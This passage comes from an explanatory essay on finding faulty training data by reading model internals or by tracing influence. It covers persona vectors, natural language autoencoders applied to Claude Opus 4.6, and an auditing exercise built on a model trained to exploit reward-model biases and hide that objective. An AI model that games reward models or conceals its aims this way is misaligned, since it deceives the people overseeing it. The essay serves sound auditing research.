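| Thanks a customer warmly | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Training on the second example should change the chatbot very little, because it already answers that way. A quicker method skips the model's own replies and would give both examples a score of 3.0. Both methods use the model as it is before the new training, so a developer can remove suspicious examples in advance. Chen and co-authors reported that their method also caught examples that a language model judge had missed.

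Kowal and colleagues tested such scores by retraining. They used four datasets in which half the examples were normal and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mistakes in mathematics. Such narrow training can make a language model malicious on unrelated subjects. They ranked the examples by their contribution to an "evil" trait, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and had another language model rate its replies. The trait became substantially weaker in every setting. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples sometimes made the model much worse than training on the whole set. This is good evidence that the examples they found, taken together, caused the trait.

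The simple scores worked less well on the mathematics data. A wrong sum doesn't look malicious, and the quicker method sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. The method that Kowal and colleagues propose did better. It uses the influence-function formula, which estimates how each training example affected an output, but replaces the output with the strength of the concept:

$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{T} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

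Here, *f*<sub>v</sub>(*x*) is how strongly the model's activations for *x* point along *v*, and θ is the parameters. The estimate therefore depends less on the exact wording of one reply. It took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the score above and 57 for the quicker method, not counting the time to calculate *H*.

When asked about revenge, the retrained model recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to group the training examples by feature. Ordinary influence functions identified groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the concept-based version identified groups about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression. Nearly all of the examples responsible came from the bad half of the data.

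They also tried the methods on a collection of real conversations, about 2–3% of which were toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the quicker method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. These evil scores are all low, so the result is more encouraging about how little data the model needed than about safety.

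### From a description to the faulty examples

Researchers often notice odd behaviour without knowing which trait to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method for that situation, which they used at Anthropic to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It needs two copies of the language model under study. One learns to turn an activation *h* into a short text, and the other learns to turn that text back into an activation *ĥ*. Training reduces the difference between the two:

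$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The text therefore has to contain information about the activation, or the second copy could not rebuild it. The trained versions recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the word "vodka" in the prompt did not seem to cause the Russian reply, since the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The researchers examined five conversations, each with a different reply language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

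The model seemed to repeatedly represent the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated some of the training prompts into English but left their replies in the original language. Training on such pairs would teach a model to infer the user's "real" language from faint signs and answer in it. They searched the data and found such pairs. Retraining without them would be a stronger test, but such a specific guess is unlikely to have been right by chance.

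They also describe a case that may have involved wrong labels. Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave an answer such as 48 when its own written calculations gave 24. The researchers suspected the model had memorised mathematics problems with incorrect answers, and used the descriptions to investigate.

Barez and colleagues cite this work in their survey as an example of a growing practice, in which researchers use a model's internals to get a clue about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to check it. They need to check because the descriptions often contain false statements. For instance, a description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. A developer who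 took every detail literally could spend days looking for training examples that don't exist.

A more direct way to get from a model's internals to its training data is to look up similar passages. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) converts an internal vector for part of the model's output into a form that can be compared with an index of the training text, then retrieves the closest passages. The paper calls this a scalable proxy for influence, not a causal account. A passage about loans may resemble an output about loans without having affected it.

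### The search for a hidden objective

The clearest comparison between reading a model's internals and reading its training data comes from a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, in which Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective. They first added invented documents to its training text, including a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models have 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal this.

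Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not discover it. The result shows that access matters, but not which kind, since the successful teams had both.

Later work made the training data look more important. Bricken and co-authors gave the task to AI agents equipped with a sparse autoencoder. The agents could succeed when the autoencoder had been trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when it had been trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the autoencoder may have been mainly a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents.

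They therefore repeated the exercise with AI agents that had different combinations of tools, and trained the tools for reading internals only on text without the invented documents. Some agents that had text descriptions of activations identified the model's objective without seeing any training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the descriptions of the activations at that point linked them to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected the biases.

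The descriptions also helped agents that could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the text from the first stage, which contained the invented documents, simple searching worked well and the descriptions added nothing. Agents with all the data did worse than these. They tended to assume that the fault came from later training and searched mostly there.

These results depend on some of the researchers' choices. They changed the grading rule before grading the agents because they found that an earlier version gave too little credit to evidence from internals. The descriptions also mentioned reward models only when the tool read a layer near the middle of the network, where earlier research had located the relevant feature. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

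### When reading internals is worth the trouble

A developer who can search the training data might reasonably skip reading the internals, since the exercise above shows that searching can be faster and just as successful. Describing activations in words also takes a lot of computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, one stage of training the tool that writes the descriptions took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the tool must then generate about 500 words or pieces of words for each activation.

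But developers must know what to look for when they search training data. A developer who saw only that Opus 4.6 had answered in Russian might have searched for Russian text and found a great deal of harmless material. The descriptions of the model's internals suggested looking for mismatched pairs. Of the two methods, only reading internals is available to a bank that can run a model but can't see its training data. The bank could learn that something is probably wrong, but it couldn't confirm the cause.

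A strange feature in a network is weak evidence that its training data was inadequate. The network may contain a feature for fraud because it needs to recognise fraud, and a feature that looks improper may have no effect on any output. Even when a method attributes a failure to particular training examples, those examples may not have caused it. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models trained on synthetic tabular data. As the experimenters made a model's failure more severe, the attribution shifted towards training examples with a matching fault, but for some kinds of failure the shift was weak or no different from that in control cases. The paper therefore treats attribution as supporting evidence, and retraining with changed data as the test of whether the examples matter.

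Missing data are harder to find by reading internals, because a network can't form a feature for something absent from its training data. Additive models are a partial exception. The pneumonia model's graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues found that the records contained no heart rates in that range. The records gave them as 0, apparently because hospital staff had considered them normal. The graph for age also showed an apparent drop in risk above 100, probably because so few patients were that old. Caruana and colleagues recommend showing the number of patients at each value beside every graph, so that readers can see where the model's estimates rest on little or no data.

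This works only for variables in the records. If a hospital left out every patient who spoke no English and did not record patients' language, no graph would show the omission.

### Which faults each route catches

| Fault in the data | Evidence from retracing decisions | Evidence from reading internals |
|---|---|---|
| A group or situation is missing | Influence functions pointed to the four young children left in hospital records after researchers removed 20 others | The heart-rate graph revealed a gap; the cases from neural networks include nothing similar |
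| A shortcut is present | Maps exposed the copyright tag on horse pictures and the markers on X-rays, but people often missed planted signals they had no reason to suspect | Switching off gender features repaired the biography classifier, whose fault the researchers had planted |
| Labels or replies are wrong | Influence functions found reversed labels in a spam filter's training emails | Descriptions led to the mismatched translations behind Opus 4.6's replies in foreign languages |
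| A relevant fact is absent | An analyst could find the asthma problem if she happened to retrace an asthmatic's prediction | A readable rule exposed the asthma problem, and graphs exposed similar ones |
| Some examples teach an unwanted trait | Ordinary influence functions found harmful examples, but did worse than the concept-based version | Persona vectors found harmful examples, and retraining confirmed their effect |

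Retracing decisions has a better record of finding shortcuts that occupy a visible part of the input. It also needs less access, since a developer can use LIME on a model whose parameters she can't see. Reading internals works better when the fault is a general pattern that makes individual predictions look correct, as with asthma. The evidence for this is strongest for additive models, where a doctor can inspect every graph. For large language models, the evidence is mostly a few successful investigations and tests on faults that researchers planted, so nobody yet knows how often a developer would read a faulty model's internals and miss the fault.
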